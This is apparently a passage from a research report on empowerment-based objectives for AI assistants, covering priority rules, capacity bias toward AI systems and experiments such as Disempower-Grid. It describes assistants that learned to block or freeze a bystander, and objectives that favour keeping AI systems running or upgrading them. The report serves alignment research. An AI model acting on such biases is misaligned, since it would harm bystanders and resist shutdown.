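Heitzig and Potham use either inequality aversion or limited trade-off to select the curve. Disempowerment focus alone would be enough, since it requires a curve that levels off, and neither a straight line nor a growing exponential does (own inference). A designer who finds the rule too severe would therefore have to lower ξ or give up delay invariance or disempowerment focus, because dropping inequality aversion and limited trade-off would leave the curve unchanged.

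As with individual power, additivity across the non-interacting parts of one person's life fixes the logarithm, which doesn't affect which situation ranks highest.

### Protecting the last bit

Heitzig and Potham's Corollary 4.1 gives the amount of protection ξ provides. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, raising k people from 1 bit each to any level can't make up for reducing one other person from 1 bit to zero.

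Suppose ξ = 2 and four people have 1 bit each. Each person's term is 2⁻² = 0.25, so the terms total 1. If one person loses their bit, their term alone becomes 1. The other three terms would stay above zero however much power those people gained, so the total would exceed 1 and the aggregate would fall.

A person's last choice is protected however much three other people would gain, but the protection fails with a fifth person. The terms now total 1.25 at the start, so the four others' gains make up for the loss once they have slightly more than 2 bits each, which is little more than one bit above where they started (own calculation).

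In the 2025 version of the theory, Heitzig and Potham set ξ = 1, which protects a person's last binary choice against one other person. They connect this protection to minimal individual rights and acknowledge that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme. To protect the choice against everyone else on Earth, ξ would have to be about 33 (own calculation).

### From the plain sum to the minimum

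When ξ is very small, 2^(−ξI) is close to 1 − 0.69ξI, and for N agents the aggregate becomes

P ≈ −log₂ N + ξ × (average score)

With a fixed number of agents, this ranks outcomes as the plain sum does. When ξ is large, the lowest score produces by far the largest term, so P is close to ξ times that score and the assistant ranks outcomes by their worst-off agent. Raising ξ moves the assistant gradually from ranking by the plain sum to ranking by the minimum.

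The table extends Heitzig and Potham's human-only aggregate to the running example. It treats every outcome as a separate goal so that empowerment can stand in for individual power. Each entry is the amount by which an intervention reduces the sum of the terms (own calculations).

| ξ | Releasing the hen | Better device | More compute | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.024 | Compute |
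| 0.01 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.061 | Device |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.457 | 0.0000009 | Hen |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.031 | Less than 10⁻⁶⁰ | Hen |

The choice changes from compute to the device at ξ ≈ 0.007 and from the device to the hen at ξ ≈ 0.081. These thresholds depend on the size of the scores. If every agent had twice as many steps, all the scores would double and both thresholds would halve. At ξ = 0.05, this longer window alone would make an assistant switch from buying the device to releasing hens (own calculations).

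At ξ = 1 the rule gives almost no weight to whether the AI system gains influence or keeps what it has. Pausing it for five of its twenty steps raises the sum of the terms by less than 10⁻⁴⁴, so an assistant would accept a pause for practically any benefit to anyone else. The rule therefore removes the strong reason to keep AI systems running that the plain sum creates. But it gives nearly as little weight to losses among people who have many options. Adding a third position to one person's switch would outweigh cutting 27 unimpaired people from 20 bits to 10 (own calculations).

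The same value of ξ gives agents almost equal weight when the assistant chooses whom to save. Suppose an agent that dies or shuts down for good is still counted, with zero bits. Losing the person with the single switch then lowers the sum by 0.97, losing a free hen lowers it by 0.999, and losing an unimpaired person or the AI system lowers it by almost exactly 1. The AI system no longer counts as much as ten people, but two free hens count for more than one person (own calculations).

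### Bits or option counts

Economists have two standard families of rules for inequality-averse sums. The rules behind the Atkinson index give the same ranking if everyone's amount is multiplied by the same number. The rules behind the Kolm–Pollak index give the same ranking if everyone's amount rises by the same number of units.

The square root of bits belongs to the Atkinson family. Doubling the window would not change its ranking, but adding 10 bits to everyone would. The device would then add 1.60, the compute 1.32 and the hen's release 1.31, so the hen would drop from first place to last. Heitzig and Potham's rule belongs to the Kolm–Pollak family, so doubling the window can change its choices, but adding 10 bits to everyone changes none of them (own calculations). This difference matters when a modeller refines the resolution, because that adds the same number of bits to agents that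 control the same number of dimensions.

A person with I bits has X = 2^I options, so giving everyone one more bit doubles everyone's options. As Heitzig and Potham noted in 2025, their rule therefore has constant absolute inequality aversion in bits and constant relative inequality aversion in option counts. Each person contributes −X^(−ξ), which is an Atkinson rule for option counts with parameter ε = 1 + ξ. The plain sum of bits is the case ε = 1 (own calculation).

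A designer who calls the objective concave therefore also needs to say what it is concave in. The square root of the option count is concave in options but grows exponentially in bits. Under that rule, releasing the hen adds 31, the device adds about 1,018 and the compute adds about 10³⁶ (own calculations). Although the rule looks prioritarian, it is biased towards the AI system far more strongly than the plain sum is.

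Heitzig and Potham calculate that, at ξ = 1 and when people have many options, their rule accepts taking one of k options from someone if another person with k options gains two, or if a person with 2k options gains five. The plain sum would accept a gain of three for the person with 2k options (own calculation).

### A bias towards the simplest agents

The priority rule can also produce the opposite of capacity bias. At ξ = 1, releasing one hen counts about as much as supplying 32 people with the better device. An assistant that had to choose between releasing one hen and supplying 31 people would therefore release the hen and leave the people with their single switches (own calculation).

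Multiplying the hen's term by a fixed status weight of 1/3 would only reduce this number from 31 people to 10, because the rule still makes the gap between zero bits and five so large. With the square root, which is much milder, devices for two people would outweigh the hen (own calculations).

A priority rule favors agents with low scores, whatever the reason for the score. Suppose a program has one command, which changes nothing it can read, and the assistant could add a second that would give it 1 bit of empowerment. At ξ = 1, that addition would outweigh devices for 16 people (own calculation). If the designer had put all agents on the list, the assistant would spend its time adding commands to idle programs. The rule therefore keeps highly capable AI systems from outweighing people, but it doesn't keep large numbers of trivial ones from doing so.

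Some agents may be unable to rise above zero bits, such as an animal so simple that the model gives it no choice of outcomes. Each such agent always adds 1 to the sum of the terms. With M of them, P can never exceed −log₂ M, so every doubling of their number lowers that limit by one bit. An assistant would therefore have a reason to prevent such agents from coming into existence, even if their lives were good.

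These agents add the same amount to every option, so they don't affect a strict maximiser's decisions about anyone else. But Heitzig and Potham avoid strict maximisation, in case their metric misses something important. Their robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βP), using the long-term version of P. β sets how strongly the robot prefers better actions, and their simulated robot used β = 5.

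In a single decision between releasing the hen and doing nothing, with ξ = 1 and the result scored once, the odds of release are 32⁵ to 1, or about 34 million to 1. If the list also contains a hundred agents stuck at zero, the odds fall to 1.05 to 1, which is almost even (own calculations). The dead would have the same effect if the designer kept them on the list at zero bits. The designer could compensate by raising β, but would then lose the caution that soft maximisation provides.

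### Mice and people

A version of this problem arises in the ethics of equality. In *Of Mice and Men* (2005), Peter Vallentyne points out that an ordinary mouse has far less wellbeing than almost any human. If mice have a claim to equality, it seems that people must transfer enormous resources to them. The priority view faces the same difficulty, because mice also have a low absolute level of wellbeing.

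Kagan's argument against equal consideration relies on such transfers seeming absurd. *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks* (Crummett, 2021) quotes a passage in which he imagines public policies that leave out expensive cheeses for mice and seeds for birds. Kagan sees no reason why distribution should matter for people and not for animals, so he would apply distributive principles to both but adjust each principle to moral status. For instance, a mouse would have a lower minimum than a person, so a mouse living an ordinary life might fall short of it by little or nothing.

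Nils Holtug, by contrast, argues in *Equality for Animals* (2007) that both equality and priority apply to animals. The practical demands of this view may be smaller than Kagan's cheese example suggests. Crummett notes that the capacities that let people flourish probably also let them suffer more, so the worst-off humans may be worse off than any mouse. People can also usually gain more from help, so it may still make sense to focus on them, as long as a large benefit to someone better off can outweigh a tiny one to someone worse off.

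Neither point applies well to empowerment. Channel capacity can't be negative, so a person in agony who can do nothing scores zero, the same as a caged hen, and no human can score lower. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule, a person who already has many options can gain very little more. At ξ = 1, giving a free hen a fifth available action would outweigh giving unlimited options to 688 unimpaired people (own calculation).

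McMahan (2005), in *Our fellow creatures*, argues against one way of avoiding the problem, which is to say that humans outrank mice simply because they are human. He defends "moral individualism" against claims that membership in the human species, or participation in a human form of life, is enough to give someone a higher status than an animal. Elsewhere he has argued that an individual is unfortunate when its life goes badly compared with what its own psychological capacities allow. On that view, a healthy mouse is not unfortunate, however little wellbeing it has.

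For empowerment, this means that the designer divides each agent's score by that agent's ceiling, then applies the priority rule. With square roots, releasing the hen adds 1, the device adds 0.50 and the compute adds 0.09 (own calculations). Once free, the hen is at her ceiling and has no further claim, which stops the endless transfers. But the result depends on where the designer sets the ceilings.

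Crummett thinks our reactions to such cases depend on what caused the inequality. In fantasy stories, elves live many times longer than humans with similar minds, and readers don't conclude that society should heavily favour humans. Readers would object if the elves lived longer because they had seized the medicine. If natural gaps don't matter morally, the gap between people and mice gives mice no special claim, even if both have equal status. If natural gaps do matter, our intuitions about elves are wrong, and we shouldn't trust our intuitions about mice either. Crummett concludes that Kagan can't use the mice to argue against equal status.

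In the running example, the hen scores zero because someone caged her, while the difference between a free hen and an unimpaired person comes mostly from their bodies. The AI system scores higher than both because of design and investment. A priority rule does not account for these causes because it uses only the scores (own inference).

A designer might instead prevent many tiny gains from outweighing a large one. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, considers an argument of this kind. Most people would save one life rather than cure any number of mild headaches, which suggests that benefits to very simple animals might be irrelevant when a human life is at stake. Lohmar rejects the argument by imagining a species whose capacity for welfare is far greater than ours. The same principle would favour saving one member of that species over any number of human lives.

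This is a practical concern when the list includes an AI system. Suppose the assistant ignores any gain smaller than a tenth of the largest gain on offer. The compute adds 40 bits, so gains of 4 bits or more count, which includes those of the hen and the person. If the system and its upgrade were ten times as fast, the compute would add 400 bits, the threshold would rise to 40 bits, and the assistant would ignore both the hen and the person (own calculations).

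A surprising result may also come from only one part of an objective, which is worth identifying before rejecting the whole. Rethink Priorities' *Don't Balk at Animal-Friendly Results* makes this point about estimates on which chickens and humans can have roughly equal welfare at a given time. Combined with utilitarianism, such estimates probably imply a huge shift of resources to animals, which the essay attributes to utilitarianism rather than to the estimates. Here, with the same scores, the hen outweighs 31 people at ξ = 1 but fewer than two under the square root, so the surprising result comes from the strength of the priority and not from the 10 bits assigned to the hen.

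### Guaranteed minimum levels

A designer could replace graded priority with a minimum level of empowerment for every agent. In one version, the AI adds up how far each agent falls short of the minimum and tries to reduce the total. The table shows how much each intervention would reduce this total (own calculations).

| Minimum | Releasing the hen | Better device | More compute | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
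| 5 bits for everyone | 5 | 0 | 0 | Hen |
| 10 bits for everyone | 10 | 5 | 0 | Hen |
| 20 bits for everyone | 10 | 15 | 0 | Device |
| 250 bits for everyone | 10 | 15 | 40 | Compute |
| 5 for the hen, 20 for the person, 200 for the AI system | 5 | 15 | 0 | Device |

A low minimum ends the AI system's claims, but it also ends the hen's once she reaches it, whereas a priority rule always gives her some further claim. A very high minimum puts everyone below it and restores the plain sum. The last row follows Kagan's suggestion of a lower minimum for animals, and its result depends on the numbers the designer picks.

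A minimum can also protect people from losing empowerment. The assistant could have a rule never to push anyone below 5 bits if they already have that much. Unlike Corollary 4.1, this rule protects a person no matter how many others would gain. It would also forbid taking a tenth of a bit from someone at 5 bits to free a million hens. Since almost any action has a small chance of pushing someone below the minimum, the designer would have to say how much risk is acceptable.

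The strictest version would require the assistant to bring every agent up to the minimum before doing anything else. A single agent that can't reach the minimum would then block all other help. Heitzig and Potham see a similar danger in using their long-term aggregate as a constraint, for example by requiring that it never fall, because the robot might have no action that meets the requirement.

A minimum also doesn't determine how to weigh agents above it. If the designer used the plain sum for them, the assistant would give every remaining resource to the AI system once the hen and the person reached the minimum. Taking the square root of empowerment above the minimum before summing would reduce this effect.

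### One person with an uncertain future

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object to the priority view itself in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Others* (2009). They think priority makes sense when different people compete for help, but not when only one person is involved. If someone might end up badly off or well off, a stranger choosing for them should aim for the greatest expected benefit, as the person would. The priority view gives extra weight to the benefit in the bad outcome, even though nobody else has a competing claim.

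Suppose an illness will leave a person with either 5 or 20 bits of empowerment, with equal probability, and an assistant must choose one aid in advance. One aid would add 3 bits in the bad outcome and the other would add 5 bits in the good outcome, so their expected gains are 1.5 and 2.5 bits. If the assistant takes the square root of empowerment before averaging over the outcomes, the first aid adds 0.59 in the bad outcome and the second adds 0.53 in the good one. The assistant therefore chooses the first aid and gives up one expected bit on the person's behalf. It would make the same choice between helping two different people, one certain to have 5 bits and the other certain to have 20 (own calculations). Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the two cases should be treated differently, because only in the case with two people does someone lose out to someone else.

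Parfit (2012), in *Another defence of the priority view*, replies to them and discusses how one-person cases differ from several-person cases and the relative importance of actual and expected benefits. One way to use the distinction between actual and expected benefits is to average each agent's score over the possible outcomes before taking the square root. The assistant would then choose the aid with the larger expected gain for the person who is ill, and still favour the worse off of two people whose scores are certain.

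Averaging before taking square roots also has a drawback, because it can favour a gamble that is certain to leave someone with nothing. Suppose the assistant can give two people 9 bits each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 20 bits and the other none. Averaging first favours the coin, by 6.32 to 6, while taking square roots first favours 9 bits each, by 6 to 4.47 (own calculations). Heitzig and Potham's rule also averages last. They add a separate parameter for aversion to uncertainty, because they want the robot to make people's futures more predictable.

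The objection is weaker for empowerment than for wellbeing, because it assumes that each unit is an equal benefit. If the 3 bits would help the person more in sickness than the 5 bits would in good health, the person would themselves choose to prepare for the bad outcome. To check this, a designer must find out how much a bit is worth to a person at 5 bits and at 20.

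## Testing an objective for capacity bias

The calculations so far assume an assistant that knows every score exactly and always picks the best option. A trained assistant works from estimates, and the agents around it can interfere with each other. Researchers have simulated several agents sharing a world and found that an assistant can raise one agent's empowerment by reducing another's. They have not tested whether an assistant favours an agent because it has more actions or finer sensors.

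### A user, a bystander and an assistant

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds that each contain an assistant and two simulated people. The assistant tries to empower one person, the user. Its objective ignores the other, a bystander who can also act. Similarly, a hospital robot that helps a nurse also affects patients and other staff.

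Both people can move in four directions but can't pass through each other. Each earns a reward for reaching a star, and in some grids they must touch a key first. They can stand on the star together, and neither person's reward depends on the other's, so they have no reason to compete. Only the assistant can move boxes, and its abilities differ between the four main grids.

| What the assistant can do | What happened |
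|---|---|
| Push and pull boxes next to it | It left a box in the hallway that the bystander needed |
| Push boxes but not pull them | It helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much |
| Move any box without being in the grid itself | The bystander still lost empowerment |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander |

Yang and colleagues first had the user and the bystander learn by trial and error to reach their goals while the assistant acted at random. They then fixed the two people's behaviour and trained the assistant to raise a score for the user, without access to either person's goal. They tried four scores: an estimate of the user's empowerment, the variance of the user's final states, the number of states the user could reach, and the entropy of the final states.

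The empowerment estimate assumes that the user picks every action equally often, and measures how much those actions reveal about where the user ends up. It can't exceed the channel capacity, but it can be much lower.

They classed a result as disempowerment if the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell between the first five rounds of training and the last five. They also compared both people's scores with their scores under an assistant that acted at random. A revised version by Yang and colleagues, titled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measures the bystander's loss against a reference assistant.

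In the first grid, the user starts trapped in a corner, with less empowerment and reward than the bystander. The assistant learned to free the user by pushing a box, which then blocked the hallway. Stepping aside without touching the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did.

The bystander lost empowerment in all four grids and under all four scores, and the effects were statistically significant. Yang and colleagues show the size of these losses as training curves, so the evidence shows how often the harm occurs more clearly than how large it is. They made 110 variations of the first grid by moving the key and the goals, and the assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, and the assistant couldn't push the box there.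 The harm also occurred when the two people had different goals.

Yang and colleagues designed the layouts by hand, so the figure of 106 out of 110 does not estimate how often an assistant would harm bystanders in a home or hospital. They say the harm requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person or robot can pass through at a time. They started the user in a corner to make the contrast as strong as possible, though they say the harm can occur without a corner start.

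### Adding the bystander to the objective

Yang and colleagues then used their estimator to train an assistant to maximise joint empowerment, the unweighted sum of the user's and the bystander's scores. This objective left the bystander with significantly more empowerment than the user-only objective did.

The paper is inconsistent about how often the bystander gained. In the main text, the bystander's empowerment increased in 52% of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. In the appendix, it increased in 51 layouts (48%), and the bystander was still disempowered in the other 55. Where the bystander gained, they ended up 2.08% above their level with a random assistant. In the other layouts they ended up 0.59% below it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Joint empowerment therefore mostly returned the bystander to about the level they would have had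 with a random assistant.

The user earned significantly less reward than under the user-only objective, and the bystander earned significantly more. In the original layout, both still did better than with a random assistant. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, an earlier conference abstract by the same team, had reported extensions of empowerment that help one person without harming another. The later results show that protecting the bystander can make the assistant less helpful to the user.

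Yang and colleagues regard the user's loss as a problem because the assistant is supposed to work for the user. The revised version adds that accepting this loss might fit society's values better, and leaves the question open. Yang and colleagues also doubt that joint empowerment would work well with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what actions each of them can take. This would be harder to know in a mixed group of hens, people and AI systems.

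The user and the bystander had the same moves, and the estimator recorded the position of each. Their starting scores differed only because they stood in different places. Neither agent had greater capacity for the plain sum to favour, so these results provide no evidence for or against capacity bias.

### Pendulums, crowds and game characters

Shah and colleagues' experiment with two linked pendulums comes closest to a test with unequal agents. Each pendulum sensed its own angle and controlled the torque at its own hinge, and the researchers varied each one's maximum torque. A higher maximum lets a pendulum push harder, which can raise its empowerment score, but both pendulums had the same number of controls, the same kind of sensor and the same number of time steps.

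When their strengths were similar, the two pendulums could swing upright together, though each generally had less empowerment than a pendulum that dominated a weaker partner. No assistant was summing their empowerment, so the stronger pendulum's dominance is not an example of capacity bias.

The same paper simulates a flock of 125 identical agents. Under a standard flocking rule, in which each agent turns to match its neighbours, average empowerment fell as the flock lined up. When each agent also steered to maximise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions and the average stayed much higher.

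In another run, 99 agents maximised the empowerment of one chosen leader. The leader's empowerment rose as it moved against the flock, while the others lined up and gave up their freedom of direction. The leader had the same equipment as the others and benefited only because Shah and colleagues had chosen it. A plain-sum maximiser would accept this outcome only if the leader gained more bits than the others lost in total, which would be more likely if the leader were much better equipped (own inference).

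Earlier experiments also used agents with similar equipment. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv placed two agents on an 8 × 8 grid and varied their size and how much each could sense of the other's position. Sensing more of the other agent raised empowerment only if the two could collide. If they were so large that they collided most of the time, empowerment fell again.

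In a second experiment, Capdepuy and colleagues placed up to about a hundred agents on a larger grid and compared three sensors. Empowerment was highest at an intermediate density, where agents affected each other but could still move. The more complex sensors gave lower scores when the calculation ignored what an agent had sensed before acting, since a detailed reading is hard to link to an action without knowing the situation. Finer sensing therefore doesn't always raise the calculated score. But they changed the sensors only between runs, so no agent shared a grid with a better-equipped one.

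In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton used a weighted sum to control a player's companion in a simple dungeon game (*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*). The weights were 0.5 for the player's empowerment, 0.2 for the companion's own, and 0.3 for the companion's influence on what the player sensed. The last term kept the companion close enough to help. The researchers found these weights by experimenting, and judged the results by watching the companion in a few scenarios. When the player was one hit from death, for example, the companion sacrificed itself to save them.

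All the characters could move, shoot or do nothing. The player's sensor also registered whether the game was running, won or lost, which could add at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, to the player's score (own calculation). Guckelsberger and colleagues did not vary this difference or measure its effect.

The researchers found a problem with injuries. A wounded character in the game could act as well as a healthy one until it died, so the companion protected the player only if it could look far enough ahead to foresee the player's death. They solved this by making a character's actions fail more often as its health fell. The companion then tried to prevent injuries, because they lowered the player's score. This result doesn't show how the companion would treat a player who was already impaired and so had fewer bits to lose.

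None of these experiments tested whether an assistant favours the agent with greater sensorimotor richness, so capacity bias remains a prediction derived from the definition of empowerment.

### Five checks

A designer can look for the bias by changing one feature of a situation and seeing whether the assistant's decision changes when it shouldn't. Five such checks cover the main problems found so far.

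1. Refine one agent's sensors without giving it any useful new ability. The objective fails if the assistant buys the sensor instead of giving someone real help, or if it starts to put the agent with the new sensor first.
2. Impair one agent, for example by leaving a person with 2 of their 16 actions. The objective fails if the assistant becomes less willing to save that person.
3. Replace one agent by copies that share its hardware. The objective fails if the copies together count for more than the original did.
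4. Add many very simple agents, such as programs with a single command that does nothing. The objective fails if the assistant neglects people in order to improve the programs.
5. Offer the chance to create or upgrade an agent. The objective fails if the assistant prefers a new or faster AI system to helping a person who has few options.

The last two checks assume that the person has a stronger claim than the AI system. A designer who thinks the two claims are equally strong would need a different test case. The tests should also include a case where someone clearly needs help and helping leaves nobody worse off, because an assistant that never did anything would pass most of the other checks.

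The table applies the checks to the running example. The first row shows the value each rule assigns to the better device for the person, for comparison with the first, fourth and fifth checks. In the sensor check, the AI system starts with 100 bits because it registers only the content of its messages. A new sensor would also register their wording and raise its score to 200 bits. In the impairment check, the assistant can save either one unimpaired person or three people who each rely on a single switch. In the copies check, the AI system becomes ten copies with 20 bits each, and the entries show how much losing the whole machine would count before and after the change.

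The ceilings are 20 bits for each person, 240 for the AI system, 20 for each copy and 1 for each simple program. The fixed weights are 1 for people and 0.1 for software. The priority rule is Heitzig and Potham's with ξ = 1, and its entries are changes in the sum of the terms. Anyone who dies remains in the calculation at zero bits. All entries are this report's own calculations, some from earlier sections.

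| Check | Plain sum | Ceiling normalisation | Fixed weights | Priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For comparison: better device | 15 | 0.75 | 15 | 0.031 |
| 1. New sensor for the AI system | Fails: 100 | Passes: 0.42 | Passes: 10 | Passes: less than 10⁻³⁰ |
| 2. Three impaired people or one unimpaired | Fails: 15 or 20 | Fails: 0.75 or 1 | Fails: 15 or 20 | Passes: 2.91 or 1 |
| 3. AI system before and after copying | Passes: 200, 200 | Fails: 0.83, 10 | Passes: 20, 20 | Fails: 1, 10 |
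| 4. Simple programs needed to outweigh the device, if each gains 1 bit | Fails at 16 | Fails at 1 | Fails at 151 | Fails at 1 |
| 5a. Upgrade the AI system | Fails: 40 | Passes: 0.17 | Passes: 4 | Passes: less than 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| 5b. Create a second AI system | Fails: 200 | Fails: 0.83 | Fails: 20 | Passes: slightly below 0 |

Every rule fails at least two checks, and some passes depend on the numbers. With fixed weights, the assistant would buy the new sensor if it added more than 150 bits. With ceiling normalisation, it would buy the sensor if the designer had set the ceiling at 120 bits, based on content alone, and had not capped the scores. The sensor would then add 0.83, more than the device would (own calculations).

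A designer should also run each check on a weak agent. Under the priority rule, a new sensor for the AI system does not count, but a sensor that gave an idle program its first bit of empowerment would rank ahead of the person's device. Under ceiling normalisation, refining a sensor can make an agent's need look smaller, as it did for the hen confined to half her ground.

A stricter version of the impairment check makes the assistant choose between one impaired and one unimpaired person. The priority rule slightly favours the unimpaired person, so a strict maximiser would always save them. In the copies check, the priority rule gives the assistant no reason to make copies itself, but if a developer had already divided the AI system into ten, the assistant would save the copies rather than nine people (own calculations).

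### An experiment with unequal action sets

Researchers could test the prediction by changing Disempower-Grid so that the two people have different actions available. Suppose each person stands in a one-cell alcove closed off by a box, and the two halves of the grid are mirror images. The assistant can move only one box, once, so it has to choose whom to free. It maximises the sum of both people's empowerment and doesn't know their goals.

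The experimenters would then give one person extra commands that each set a display in that person's view to a different colour. The colour would not affect anyone's reward. In the revised version of Disempower-Grid, the people follow a fixed path-planning algorithm to reach their goals, so they would never use the display. The person with the extra commands would have more available actions but no greater need to leave the alcove.

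The commands should work only outside the alcoves, so that a trapped person has zero bits. Over five steps on open floor, a person without the display has 5.93 bits, as on the endless grid. With four colours, there are 225 combinations of position and colour, or 7.81 bits, and with twelve there are 553, or 9.11 bits. Freeing the person with the display would therefore add more to the sum. If four commands also worked inside the alcove, that person would already have 2.32 bits there. Freeing them would then add only 5.49 bits, less than the 5.93 bits from freeing the other person, so the assistant would free the other person (own calculations).

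The experimenters would need a different estimator from the one in the revised version of Disempower-Grid, which records only where a person ends up and so would miss the display. That estimator also assumes that people choose each action equally often, which could hide or reverse the bias. For example, an agent with 99 actions that all do the same thing and one that does something else would score 0.08 bits instead of 1 (own calculation). Extra actions don't always raise empowerment, so the experimenters should also check that the richer person's calculated score rises.

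The experiment would mainly measure how often the assistant frees the richer person. With no extra commands, it should free each person about half the time. If it doesn't, something else about the layout is affecting its choice. The experimenters should also swap which side the richer person is on and record both people's rewards. The prediction is that once the extra commands are available, the assistant will free the richer person more than half the time, and the other person will earn less reward even though their goals are equally important.

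The result would count against the prediction if the assistant freed each person about half the time, even though freeing the richer one raised the calculated sum by more. An assistant that made one random choice in each of the 110 layouts would usually free the richer person in between 41% and 59% of them (own calculation). A consistent preference for the poorer person would be stronger evidence against the prediction. Either result would show that the bias does not carry over to assistants trained in this way, but it would not refute the mathematics, since a perfect maximiser has to choose the larger sum.

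The experiment would need little compute. Yang and colleagues report that training the two people and the assistant on one layout takes 55 seconds on a single graphics card, so five runs for every combination of 110 layouts, four sizes of action set and both sides would take about 67 hours (own calculation). A more accurate estimator could be slower.

The same grid could be used to compare rules. Equal fixed weights would give the same result as the plain sum. Under ceiling normalisation, if each person's ceiling were their own score on open floor, freeing either person would add 1, so the assistant should have no preference. The priority rule with ξ = 1 would still favour the richer person, because both start at zero bits, but only by 0.996 to 0.984. Under this rule, an assistant that strictly maximised would free the richer person every time, while an assistant that used Heitzig and Potham's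 soft maximisation with β = 5 would do so with odds of only 1.06 to 1 (own calculations).

A second version could give both people the commands but let only one of them see the display. Both would then have identical actions, so any preference for the person who can see it would come from sensing alone.
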